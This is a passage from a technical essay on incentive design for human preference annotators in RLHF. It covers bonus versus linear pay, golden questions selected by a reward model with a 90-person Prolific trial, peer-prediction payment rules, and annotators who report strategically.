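$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/2\pi)}{n}}$$

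| Checks | Distance above the pass mark | Distance in standard errors | Chance of missing the bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.166 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

If the annotator had kept the original distance of 0.166, the chance of failing with 1,000 checks would be less than one in ten million. Ordinary statistical tests improve that quickly because what they measure doesn't change in response to the test.

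The same paper proves that the slow $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ rate also holds for a broad class of tests based on maximum likelihood, so it is not specific to counting matches. In such a test, the company estimates quality as the level that makes the observed labels most probable and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

Linear pay avoids the problem because every extra match earns the same amount. However many matches an annotator already has, taking more care can still raise their pay, and no single check decides a large part of it.

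### When effort comes in a few fixed levels

The ranking reverses if annotators can choose only among a few levels of effort. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) showed that the gap then shrinks exponentially with the number of checks under a well-designed bonus, at the fastest exponential rate any contract can achieve. The gap shrinks much more slowly under linear pay.

Suppose an annotator can work only at η = 0.8 or η = 0.6. With $c$ = 0.98, the expected match rates are 89 and 79 percent. The company can set the pass mark a little above 79 percent, so that annotators at the higher level almost never fail. They can't lower η slightly and still pass, because the next level down is 0.6, where they would usually fail. Frick and colleagues show that the pass mark should be as lenient as possible while still making the higher level worthwhile. They cite a survey in which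 firms most often reported paying their bonus to between 75 and 100 percent of workers.

The exponential rate depends on how far apart the levels are. If the lower level is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the company needs nearly four times as many checks to distinguish it from 0.8. As the levels get closer, the advantage of the bonus disappears.

A continuous choice seems more natural for annotation, because η is a share of pairs and a tired annotator can guess on the last twenty of the day. But annotators can ease off to just above the pass mark only if they know both the mark and their own match rate. Ho and colleagues got poor results with a fixed target of five typos, which fits this idea, though their experiment did not test the model. Annotators who are less sure of the mark may stay further above it than the theory predicts.

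### What a better check is worth

Both rates improve with $I$, so a company can make each check more informative instead of adding checks. The table shows linear pay for a risk-neutral annotator at η = 0.8, and the number of checks needed to reach the same gap with a risk-averse annotator, relative to $c$ = 0.98.

| $c$ | Pay slope β | Pay if no checks match | Pay if all match | Information $I$ | Relative number of checks |
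|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.59 | −0.41 | 0.18 | 2.49 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.48 | 0.24 | 1.08 | 2.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 5.3 |
| 0.36 | 1.60 | −0.92 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 1.92 | −1.08 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 26 |

Moving from expert review with $c$ = 0.3 to repeated questions with $c$ = 0.98 cuts the number of checks about 26-fold. With a bonus, the reduction is smaller because of the logarithm, and a company that needs 100 repeated questions would need about 1,600 expert checks instead.

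The 26-fold saving assumes that careful annotators almost never change their minds. If they keep only 68 percent of their choices, as people did in the small retest described earlier, $c$ is 0.36, and repeated questions need only about a third fewer checks than expert review. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the advantage also varied across the four datasets and was largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close.

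Checks are also free in the model. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and each repeat costs as much as an ordinary label. With linear pay and $c$ = 0.98, each repeat after about the eighth costs more than it saves by reducing risk. That number seems very low, and it is low only because the company in the model knows exactly how the annotator will respond to the pay rule. A company without that knowledge needs more checks just to measure label quality.

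### The case for a bonus

Bonuses are simple to explain, and annotators can see what they have to do. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* adds that a bonus with a suitable test keeps the annotator's quality within a range the company chooses, which linear pay does not guarantee.

The difference is large when the company misjudges the cost of effort. Our example has a risk-neutral annotator, 100 repeated questions and $c$ = 0.98. The company believes effort costs $0.18\eta^2$, but the true cost is a third higher, $0.24\eta^2$. The table compares a bonus of 0.3 for at least 85 matches with a linear contract that would produce the same quality if the company were right.

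| True cost of effort | η with the bonus | η with linear pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.18\eta^2$, as expected | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| $0.24\eta^2$, a third higher | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Under linear pay, the annotator weighs effort against reward at every level, so a wrong estimate of how burdensome the work is directly affects label quality. A bonus makes quality predictable because the annotator settles just above the pass mark, though this also slows the theoretical rate.

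This protection fails once careful labeling takes about 2.4 times the expected effort. The bonus is then no longer worth earning, so the annotator guesses on everything. Under linear pay, the same person would still do some careful work.

A bonus also has an advantage when the company can't fine anyone. About half of all guesses match by chance, and linear pay rewards those matches too, so the contracts in the table of check quality start from negative pay. If base pay can't fall below zero and $U_0$ is zero, linear pay becomes so expensive that the company does best with η of about 0.25, for a utility of only 0.05. In a simulation with no base pay, Liu and colleagues found that a bonus of 0.15 for matching on 85 percent of repeats produced η of about 0.82 and a utility of 0.286, close to the ideal 0.30.

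The problem is less serious for annotators with good alternatives, because the company must pay them a decent wage anyway and can cut it for poor results. With $c$ = 0.98 and η = 0.8, a $U_0$ of 0.41 is enough to bring base pay up to zero.

### Unknown costs, several kinds of effort and repeated work

To choose the best contract, the company has to know how annotators value money, how much they mind the effort and what they could earn elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest learning a good contract by trial and error, using an algorithm that tries combinations of bonus and pass mark and gradually favours those that have worked best, while still occasionally testing the others. In a simulation with 30 combinations, it reached 99.6 percent of the best combination's utility. A simpler method that tried each combination once and kept the one that appeared best reached 88.6 percent.

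The simulation ran for 1,500 rounds of 100 repeated questions each. At one round a week, that would take a single annotator almost 29 years, and trying every combination once would take 30 weeks. A company could learn faster by pooling results from many annotators, but only if their costs are similar. The algorithm also assumes that annotators treat each offer separately. Annotators who realise that good results lead to a smaller bonus or a higher pass mark have a reason to put in less effort.

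Long-term work also changes how much risk matters to annotators. The model covers a single payment, while an annotator who stays for months will have both lucky and unlucky weeks. If they can save, a missed bonus matters less, and the small gap between the two contracts shrinks further. But the threat of losing the job makes risk matter more, since one unlucky test could end all future pay.

A single number η also describes effort crudely. An annotator can read closely, check facts, or try to remember earlier answers, and a pay rule may reward some of these more than others. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) studies contracts for several kinds of hidden effort at once, but it assumes that the company's signals are right on average. Signals about annotators may well be biased. For example, an annotator can pass the repeated-question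 check by following a rule that takes little effort.

With linear pay, $c$ = 0.98 and a target of η = 0.8, the contract in the table of check quality pays a careful annotator 0.115 on average, which only just covers the effort. Someone who always picks the longer answer earns the maximum of 0.18 for almost no work. A bonus for consistency would have the same flaw.

The simulations leave out lazy rules of this kind. Liu and colleagues varied the utility curves and the rate at which careful people change their minds, and linear pay kept its advantage over the bonus. This confirms the mathematics for a range of settings, but the simulations did not involve real annotators.

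## Golden questions: choosing them and testing them on 90 annotators

An annotator who always picks the longer response can pass a self-consistency check, but will fail a test with known answers if the longer response is sometimes worse. A company can run such a test by mixing golden questions, which are pairs where it already knows the better response, into the ordinary pairs. This is cheaper than ordinary expert review because an expert judges each golden question only once, however many annotators answer it.

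Preference pairs that have a right answer are hard to find. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes choosing them with a reward model, and reports a small trial on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. People who got the golden questions right also did better on the other pairs.

### Two requirements

A golden question needs a nearly certain answer. The paper's appendix gives examples from HelpSteer that would not qualify. One prompt asks for the history of the bed, and both answers are competent essays that run from ancient platforms to adjustable beds. A careful reader could pick either, so the choice doesn't show how carefully an annotator read, and a bonus based on it would depend on chance.

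A golden question also has to look like the other pairs. Annotators who recognise the golden questions can judge those carefully, collect the bonus and guess on the rest. The paper's theorem on bonus tests assumes that annotators take the same care over golden questions as over the other pairs.

The researchers recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions. The table shows why two are not enough. It gives the chance that a careless annotator gets every golden question right, assuming their labels are coin flips.

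| Annotator | 2 questions (%) | 10 questions (%) | 30 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, but slips on 1 pair in 100 | 98 | 90 | 74 |
| Guesses on 20% of pairs | 81 | 35 | 4 |
| Guesses on 50% of pairs | 56 | 6 | Under 0.1 |
| Guesses on every pair | 25 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

With 30 questions, a company that demands a perfect score would deny the bonus to a quarter of its careful annotators. If it allows one mistake, 96 percent of careful annotators pass, but so do 18 percent of those who guess on a fifth of the pairs.

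### Letting a reward model choose

To find candidates, the researchers run a reward model over the whole unlabelled dataset. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer the first answer. The model's certainty about the pair is then

$$c = 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

This is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. A score difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The algorithm ranks all the pairs by $c$, which is the same as ranking them by score difference, and keeps as many from the top as the company needs. The researchers suggest that human experts then remove unsuitable pairs.

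They tested the ranking on six preference datasets by counting how often a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored the dataset's preferred answer higher. For most of the datasets, agreement was above 90 percent among the tenth of pairs with the highest model confidence, and substantially lower across all pairs. Two smaller reward models showed the same trend.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes all six of its datasets as human preference data, but the ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer and counted the safe one as preferred. They also left out ties from Chatbot Arena. These exclusions make the remaining labels easier to predict.

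The researchers argue that such a high match shows that the pairs are unambiguous and that the model has recovered people's true preferences. The match could also mean that the model and the annotators share a bias, like the one for dead links.

A 90 percent match isn't good enough for an answer key. If a company demands a perfect score and one of its 30 answers is wrong, every careful annotator will disagree with the key on that question and lose the bonus. The few dozen surest pairs in a large dataset should be more reliable than the surest tenth, but the experts still need to check them if annotators' pay depends on the results.

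### The trial on Prolific

The researchers recruited 90 people, gave each of them nine pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and asked them to pick the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. In one of these, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. One answer advised against it, and the other suggested hurtful posts.

Half of the participants saw the two golden questions unaltered. The other 45 saw them with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the answer to pick. Survey researchers often use such checks to catch people who aren't reading.

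Base pay was £1, and anyone who got both golden questions right earned another 50 pence. (The currency symbol is garbled in the paper, but it is almost certainly the pound sign.) Everyone was told in the task description that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

The next table shows how people did on the other seven pairs. An answer counts as correct if it matches the dataset's own label.

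| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed (%) | Accuracy of those who failed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2 | 81.1 | 11.1 |
| Marked attention checks | 90.3 | 83.3 | 7.0 |

With real golden questions, people who passed got an average of about 6.5 of the seven pairs right, and people who failed got 5.7. With marked checks, the averages were 6.3 and 5.8. The researchers conclude that real golden questions are better at identifying good annotators, but the gap between those who passed and those who failed was only about 0.3 of a question wider than with marked checks.

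### How uncertain the difference is

A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If a third of the people failed the real golden questions, a fifth failed the marked checks, and each person's answers are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 points for the 11-point gap and 10 points for the 7-point gap. The margin for the 4-point difference between the gaps is 13 points, and no other split of the participants would bring it below 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the researchers would need about 900 people in each half of the trial.

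There is fair evidence that annotators who fail real golden questions do worse on other pairs, but almost no evidence that marked checks are less useful.

The comparison was also biased against the marked checks. In the published version of the question about the ex, the added sentence is an instruction to pick the answer with the hurtful posts, although the general instructions are to pick the safer one. The researchers put that sentence at the end of the user's prompt, so a careful reader could take it for part of the conversation, pick the safer answer and fail the check. Careful people who failed this way would have raised the failing group's average and narrowed the gap.

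Failing two questions is also weak evidence against any one person. On the coin-flip model, 81 percent accuracy means judging about 62 percent of the pairs carefully, so a company that dropped everyone who failed would lose a lot of decent work. Dropping them might also change some majority labels, which Ghafouri and colleagues found can flip when inconsistent annotators are left out.

### Did the bonus make anyone more careful?

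The trial doesn't show that real golden questions influenced people's behaviour more than the marked ones, though the researchers suggest they did. A gap between those who passed and those who failed may only mean that careful people do well on all kinds of pairs. Everyone could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group working without it.

The design did allow one useful comparison, between people with marked checks and people with real golden questions. The first group could earn the bonus without reading the other seven pairs, while for the second group any of the nine might count toward it. If the bonus worked, the people with real golden questions should have been more accurate overall. With the failure rates assumed above, they would have averaged 88.5 percent and the people with marked checks 88.9 percent, a negligible difference.

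The stakes were low, though. Someone who guessed on every pair still had a one in four chance of the 50 pence, so being careful could raise an annotator's expected pay by at most about 38 pence. The paper cites a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards tied to golden questions made workers more accurate, but that study used human-resources tasks.

The seven other pairs were also easier than ordinary work, because the researchers used only pairs on which a reward model gave the labelled answer more than a 90 percent chance of being preferred. This is sensible, since accuracy means little on a close pair, but it leaves open whether people who pass golden questions take more care over difficult pairs. Even these pairs weren't all clear. In one, about taking weapons across a border, the answer that advises against smuggling also recommends packing the weapons in carry-on bags.

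Using clear pairs throughout also helped the golden questions blend in. In a normal batch, many pairs are close, so the most certain pairs in the dataset may stand out as unusually easy. The two requirements conflict to some extent, because ranking by certainty selects the least typical pairs.

Nobody trained a model on the labels from the trial, so the results don't show whether the 11-point gap would affect a finished model's performance. The researchers point out that companies can't judge annotators by that performance in practice, because training mixes data from many sources.

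### People who skim can still pass

Golden questions are better at catching people who guess than people who skim. In the coin-flip model, someone who guesses on half of the pairs gets a quarter of the golden questions wrong, however obvious they are. In the paper's other model of carelessness, a half-attentive annotator notices only half of the score difference. For both golden questions in the trial, a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 99.99 percent, which means a score difference of at least 9.2. A half-attentive annotator would notice a difference of at least 4.6, which is still enough to pick the better answer 99 percent of the time.

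Eleven such questions would catch 95 percent of the people who guess on half of the pairs, but catching the same share of half-attentive readers would take about 300. About 50 would be enough if the pairs had a score difference of 3, because half-attentive readers make more mistakes on those. If skimming is the main problem, a company would do better with golden questions that have a clear answer but take some reading than with the surest pairs.

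*Human feedback is not gold standard* suggests that annotators look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge surface qualities such as fluency than facts that take effort to check. A golden question can't reveal this skimming if the better answer is also more fluent. A company could write pairs in which the more polished answer contains a mistake that an ordinary reader can find. Ranking by certainty will rarely find such pairs if the reward model also scores polished answers highly.

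### Leaked questions and biased choices

Annotators can also share the answers. Ordinary pairs usually go to one person or a few, while the same golden questions go to many, so annotators who compare notes can look for the pairs they have all seen. The researchers acknowledge this risk and cite work on it by Checco, Bates and Demartini. They address it by using dozens of golden questions, which automatic selection makes easy to replace. A company could also send some ordinary pairs to several annotators, so that a shared pair isn't necessarily a test.

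The reward model's biases are harder to deal with. If the model favours long answers, the longer answer will tend to win in the pairs where the model is most confident. Annotators who always pick the longer answer will then do well on the test and earn a bonus for the habit that the company wants to catch.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* partly addresses this concern by having experts filter the questions and by reporting similar results from two other reward models. The experts can remove wrong answers, but the correct answers that remain can still follow a pattern. If the longer answer is right in 90 of 100 golden questions, an annotator who always picks the longer one scores 90 percent. The similar results are only weak reassurance, because reward models trained on similar data can share a bias.

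A company can check for this problem by counting how often the right answer is the longer, more formal or more cautious one. It can then balance the set of questions until annotators can't pass by following a simple rule. It would have to drop some of the pairs the model is surest about, but this is a small loss because those pairs do little to identify annotators who skim.

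## Paying by comparison with other annotators

Golden questions need an answer key, which many preference pairs don't have. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that work without one. The company gives the same pairs to two or more annotators and pays each according to how their labels compare with the others'. Researchers first studied these rules for work such as peer grading and customer reviews, and have recently adapted them to preference pairs.

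### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays an annotator for each pair on which they pick the same answer as a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose each pair has one better answer, which appears first half the time, and two careful annotators each pick it 80 percent of the time. They are both right on 64 percent of pairs and both wrong on 4 percent, so they match on 68 percent. If they both ignore the text and always pick the first answer, they match on every pair and are paid more than if they had read carefully.

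Even when everyone else is honest, an annotator can gain by lying if one kind of label is much more common. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80 percent of pairs and annotators are right 70 percent of the time. An annotator who thinks the shorter answer is better has a 37 percent chance of being right and a 45 percent chance of matching a colleague. Picking the longer answer instead raises the chance of a match to 55 percent. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that output agreement encourages people to over-report the majority answer in this way. Annotators do best by being truthful if they can always expect a colleague to be most likely to share their view, which the paper considers a strong assumption.

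### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction in 2013. Alice and Bob both label pair 1, and Bob also labels pair 2. Alice gains a point if her label on pair 1 matches Bob's label on pair 1, and loses a point if it matches his label on pair 2:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[x_1 = y_1] - \mathbf{1}[x_1 = y_2]$$

Here $x_1$ is Alice's label, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are Bob's, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. The two pairs are unrelated, so the second term measures how often Alice's and Bob's labels would match if they labeled without reading.

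| What both annotators do | Match on the same pair | Match across different pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always pick the first answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge carefully, then pick the worse answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The correction also removes the reason to hide an unusual opinion. In the example with long and short answers, each label can be recorded as "longer" or "shorter". An annotator who honestly picks the shorter answer has a 45 percent chance of matching a colleague on that pair, but only a 38 percent chance of matching a colleague's label on some other pair. The annotator therefore earns 0.07 on average by answering honestly, and would lose 0.07 on average by switching to the longer answer. An unpopular label can earn money as long as it is more popular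 on this pair than on others.

In the coin-flip model of carelessness, Alice's average score is 0.18 times her commitment level if Bob is fully careful. If Bob is careful on only 60 percent of pairs, her average score with full care is 0.11. If careful judgement costs her 2 cents' worth of effort per pair, a point must be worth at least 11 cents in the first case and 19 cents in the second to make care worthwhile. So the incentive is weakest when the company needs it most, when many annotators are already careless.

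A company could look for the right price by trial and error, but *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) warns that returning workers then have a reason to do poor work at low pay, so that the company concludes good work requires much higher pay. The paper proposes a form of cross-validation to remove this incentive.

The scores are also noisy. The company would need about 4,000 shared pairs to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. If it averages the penalty over many different pairs, it would need about 1,900, the same number it would need with an expert who agrees with careful annotators 68 percent of the time.

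The last row of the table shows another limitation, which is that annotators who all reverse their honest choices earn as much as honest ones. The company can't tell from the labels alone which group it has hired, though in practice it could by checking a few labels against the answers. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, show that the rule has only three kinds of equilibrium, where neither annotator gains by changing strategy alone. Both tell the truth, both reverse their choices, or both give labels unrelated to the answers. This result assumes that the pairs are similar in advance and that each person uses one strategy throughout.

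Real annotators are more likely to learn what pays by trying things out. Feng and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how they learn, people who favour whatever has earned them the most so far will settle on either telling the truth or reversing their labels. The proof doesn't cover every sensible way of learning. For example, two annotators who agree on a sequence of labels in advance can earn enough to have no regrets without reading any answers.

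The classical proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the pairs and about each other. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, proves that this assumption isn't needed when the pool of participants is large and diverse.

### Asking for predictions

Under Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. They earn money for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. If 40 percent of annotators prefer poem A but the average prediction was 30 percent, those who chose A earn a bonus even though they are in the minority. The rule works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each person should expect their honest answer to be more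 common than predicted.

The original rule guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many participants. Later versions need as few as three, but most still require a prediction with each answer. That could easily double the work on a preference pair, and people with no firm opinion of two greetings are unlikely to make useful predictions of other people's opinions.

### Rules made for comparisons

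Comparisons don't fit the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule perfectly. The rule treats pairs as unrelated, but if A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this connection to build a payment rule. Suppose Alice prefers poem A to poem B. Bob has compared a third poem, C, with B, and Carol has compared C with A. Alice gains if Bob preferred C to B, and loses if Carol preferred C to A.

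If Alice honestly thinks A is better than B, she should expect C to be more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose all rankings of the three poems are equally likely at first and every comparison is right 80 percent of the time. After Alice picks A, there is a 56 percent chance that a colleague picked C over B and a 44 percent chance that a colleague picked C over A. If she gains a point in the first case and loses a point in the second, her honest label earns 0.12 points on average. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule pays more, 0.18, because it uses labels that are more informative about the pair she judged, but this rule doesn't need two people to label the same pair.

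Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium. It pays annotators more than any other equilibrium in which they all behave alike, except the one in which they all reverse every choice. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry model and several other standard models of comparison. The company needs at least three answers to each prompt, so the rule suits rankings like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT better than isolated pairs. The extra comparisons can make a dataset up to six times as large.

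Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent of the 249 people in their sample would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half when random answers replaced them. All were women aged 30 to 49 who had taken more than five minutes over their rankings, and most had grown up in the same part of Japan. The researchers chose such a similar group to avoid serious violations of their assumptions, though they report that the rule also held up with looser selection. The test shows that the rule rewards real opinions over random ones, but not that it makes people more careful, because nobody in the survey was working for these payments.

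A simpler rule may be enough if annotators see the answers in different orders. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay annotators one point for each pair they rank in the same order as another annotator and subtract one for each pair they rank differently. This is output agreement again, but the company shuffles the answers separately for each annotator. Two people who always pick the first answer on their screens therefore agree only half the time and earn nothing on average. Honest annotators who agree on 68 percent of pairs earn an average of 0.36 points per pair.

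The proof requires that annotators have no reason to favour either answer before judging them. An annotator who thinks A is better should then always expect that another annotator is more likely to agree than disagree. Unlike the rule in *Carrot and Stick*, this one also allows some annotators to be more accurate than others.

In a test on the same sushi survey, real rankings generally earned more than random ones, though not at every level of pay. Payments fell steadily as the researchers swapped more neighbouring items in a person's ranking. In simulations, the payments also tracked the quality of people's rankings more closely than payments under six other rules did.

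### When the score decides a bonus

Most peer-prediction rules make honesty the best way to get a high average score. This is enough to motivate honesty if pay rises in proportion to the score, as *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) assumes for written reviews. It isn't enough if annotators get a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, because they then care about their chance of passing rather than their average score.

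Suppose the company scores Alice on two pairs with the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule and uses each pair once for the reward and once for the penalty. If she always gives the same label, she loses on one pair whatever she gains on the other, so her total is zero. If she and Bob both judge honestly and are right 80 percent of the time, her total is negative about 5 percent of the time. So if the company pays a bonus to everyone who avoids a negative score, Alice always gets it when she gives the same label without reading, but sometimes misses it when she judges honestly. This problem mostly disappears with many pairs and a pass mark well above zero, but the company has to choose the mark carefully.

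Zhang, Pennock and colleagues look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any pass mark, and find that none of the existing rules they examined does this without strong assumptions. One of those rules, peer truth serum, pays more when an annotator matches a colleague on a rare label. Suppose 20 percent of labels are "shorter", and a colleague agrees with half of an honest annotator's "shorter" labels. A match on "shorter" pays 5 points and a match on "longer" pays 1.25. Honest annotators earn 1.38 points per pair on average, compared with 1 point for someone who always says "shorter". But the annotator who always says "shorter" has a 20 percent chance of scoring 5 on any pair, twice the honest annotator's chance, and so can be more likely to earn a bonus that requires a very high score.

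A lottery solves this problem. The company converts the score into a probability of winning a prize, so a higher average score always means a better chance. The drawback is that pay depends more on luck. If scores from −1 to 1 become probabilities from 0 to 1, an honest annotator with an average score of 0.18 wins 59 percent of the time, and someone who guesses wins 50 percent of the time. Running a separate lottery for each batch of pairs and averaging the results reduces the luck somewhat.

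Zhang, Pennock and colleagues also propose a rule called enforced agreement, which works only when there are two possible labels, so it would not work on a form that allows ties. The company decides in advance how many of each label it expects, for instance 50 "longer" and 50 "shorter". If an annotator says "longer" 60 times, the company randomly changes ten of these to "shorter" before it counts matches with a colleague, so annotators gain nothing by over-reporting the popular label. In their experiments, effort affected scores more, relative to luck, under this rule than under most others that are safe to use with a bonus.

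Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, build a model specifically for RLHF, in which annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They set out three properties that a payment rule should have:

- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility. The name suggests that annotators should not be able to settle into labelling without looking.
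- ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a version of the usual condition that honesty is the best reply to honest colleagues.
- Effort competitiveness, which concerns whether working hard is worthwhile compared with working less.

The paper proposes a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Proving that the rule has all three properties is still a goal, so the paper is more a research plan than a finished result.

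### Agreeing on length

All these rules assume that annotators can agree with a colleague only by judging the answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people can usually agree on something easier to observe. Students grading an essay notice its length and spelling mistakes before they have read it, and annotators can see at once which of two answers is longer.

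Suppose Alice and Bob both always pick the longer answer, which appears first half the time. If the company records labels as "first" or "second", their labels always match on shared pairs and match half the time on different pairs. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule then pays them 0.50 on average, nearly three times what they would earn by labeling honestly. Shuffling the order for each annotator doesn't help, because both can still see which answer is longer.

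Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no rule can avoid this problem in every situation if it uses only the annotators' reports and is designed without advance knowledge of their statistical pattern. Their proof uses a cue that takes less effort than careful judgement but produces exactly the same pattern of agreement. A rule based only on the reports must pay the same for both, so all the annotators are better off using the cue.

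Their remedy is for a trusted person to check some of the labels. They show that adding peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, at least if the company wants honesty to be more attractive than any shared shortcut. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 percent of pairs, careful judgement takes effort equivalent to 0.05 points, and a check uses the Dasgupta-Ghosh formula with the correct answers in place of Bob's. On a checked pair, an annotator then earns 0.30 points for careful work and 0.10 for picking the longer answer.

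If the company pays a flat rate for unchecked pairs, it has to check 25 percent of all pairs to make care worthwhile. If it instead pays for agreement on unchecked pairs (peer prediction), it has to check 71 percent before the group earns more from honest work than from picking the longer answer, because that shortcut earns so much on the unchecked pairs. Doubling the value of a point halves the checks needed under flat pay, to 12.5 percent, but lowers them only to 66 percent under peer prediction, because it also doubles the reward for the shortcut.

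This comparison is harsh on peer prediction in requiring that honesty beat the best shortcut the whole group could adopt, since annotators who have never met may not all adopt the same one. In the experiments that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite, people reported truthfully in three studies, including the 2011 comparison of 14 pay schemes, but colluded on uninformative answers in another. Annotators could converge on length even without speaking to each other, because it is such an obvious cue.

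A company that knows the cue can also stop annotators from profiting from it. If it records each label as "longer" or "shorter" before applying the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, someone who always picks the longer answer gives the same label every time and earns nothing. Honest annotators in this example still earn about 0.17. The company would have to repeat this for formatting, tone and any other cue, and can't do this for cues it hasn't thought of. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* suggests rephrasing the answers for each annotator as well as shuffling them, but concedes that its rule works less well when people share easy cues. Rephrasing might also change the tone or clarity that the annotator is supposed to judge.

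A chatbot is a more dangerous shared cue, because two annotators who ask the same one will give matching labels on nearly every pair. The company can subtract the agreement that a model's own labels would predict, as in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, but it has to guess which model annotators are using.

Some trusted checks therefore seem necessary, and golden questions are a cheap way to make them. In 2015, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed another option for peer grading, in which people are arranged in layers. The teacher checks only the top layer, and each lower layer earns its reward by agreeing with the one above, so if the people at the top are honest, those below have a reason to be honest too.

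### When tastes really differ

Peer prediction does the most damage where annotators hold firm but different preferences. Suppose 70 percent of annotators like rhyming poems and the rest prefer free verse, and they compare pairs with one poem of each kind, shown in random order. Someone who likes rhyme matches a random colleague 70 percent of the time and earns an average of 0.20 per pair under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. Someone who prefers free verse loses 0.20 by answering honestly and earns 0.20 by pretending to like rhyme. The company would end up with labels that all favor rhyme.

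Recording the labels as "rhyming" and "free" removes the pressure to lie, because each person then always gives the same label and everyone earns zero. It also removes the reward for work, because the rule measures whether people agree about particular pairs, and there is nothing to measure when each person's choice depends only on a fixed taste.

Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that their rule may fail on polarised subjects such as politics. They give the example of buyers ranking the features of a phone, where an early adopter whose pay depends on the answers of two late adopters may earn more by lying. They think the rule is suitable for judging language model answers, because people widely agree on their quality. Wide agreement is plausible for factual errors, but much less so for length and format, the most common causes of disagreement in the audits of preference data.

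They also describe a rule that rewards people for matching their friends and penalises them for matching strangers. They applied it to data from the music website Last.fm, scoring 1,892 users on whether they listened to Lady Gaga. The average payment was 0.37 for real answers and close to zero for random ones. A company could use the same idea to compare annotators with others who share their tastes, so that they don't lose money for holding a minority view. It would first have to find out which annotators have similar tastes, and annotators might then answer as they think their group would.

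Bayesian truth serum works better for annotators with minority opinions, because it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and an unpopular answer can still be. Asking an annotator the same question more than once avoids penalizing minority opinions, because it compares each person's answers only with their own earlier ones.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

Even annotators who work hard may lie, because they care how the finished model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, which we can describe with two annotators and two styles of answer. One annotator cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth.

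| | Accuracy | Warmth | Average satisfaction of the two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Style B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both annotators are honest, a developer who maximises average satisfaction chooses style A. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it. The two reports on warmth then cancel out, so the developer sees only the preference for accuracy and chooses style B. The first annotator's satisfaction rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the second's falls to zero.

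There is little evidence of how often paid annotators do this. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) cites people who give extreme ratings of 0 or 10 to move an average, and weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain. A contractor who labels a small part of a huge dataset has little influence on the result and perhaps little interest in it. The risk seems greater when a developer asks the public, or an interest group, to help decide how a model should behave.

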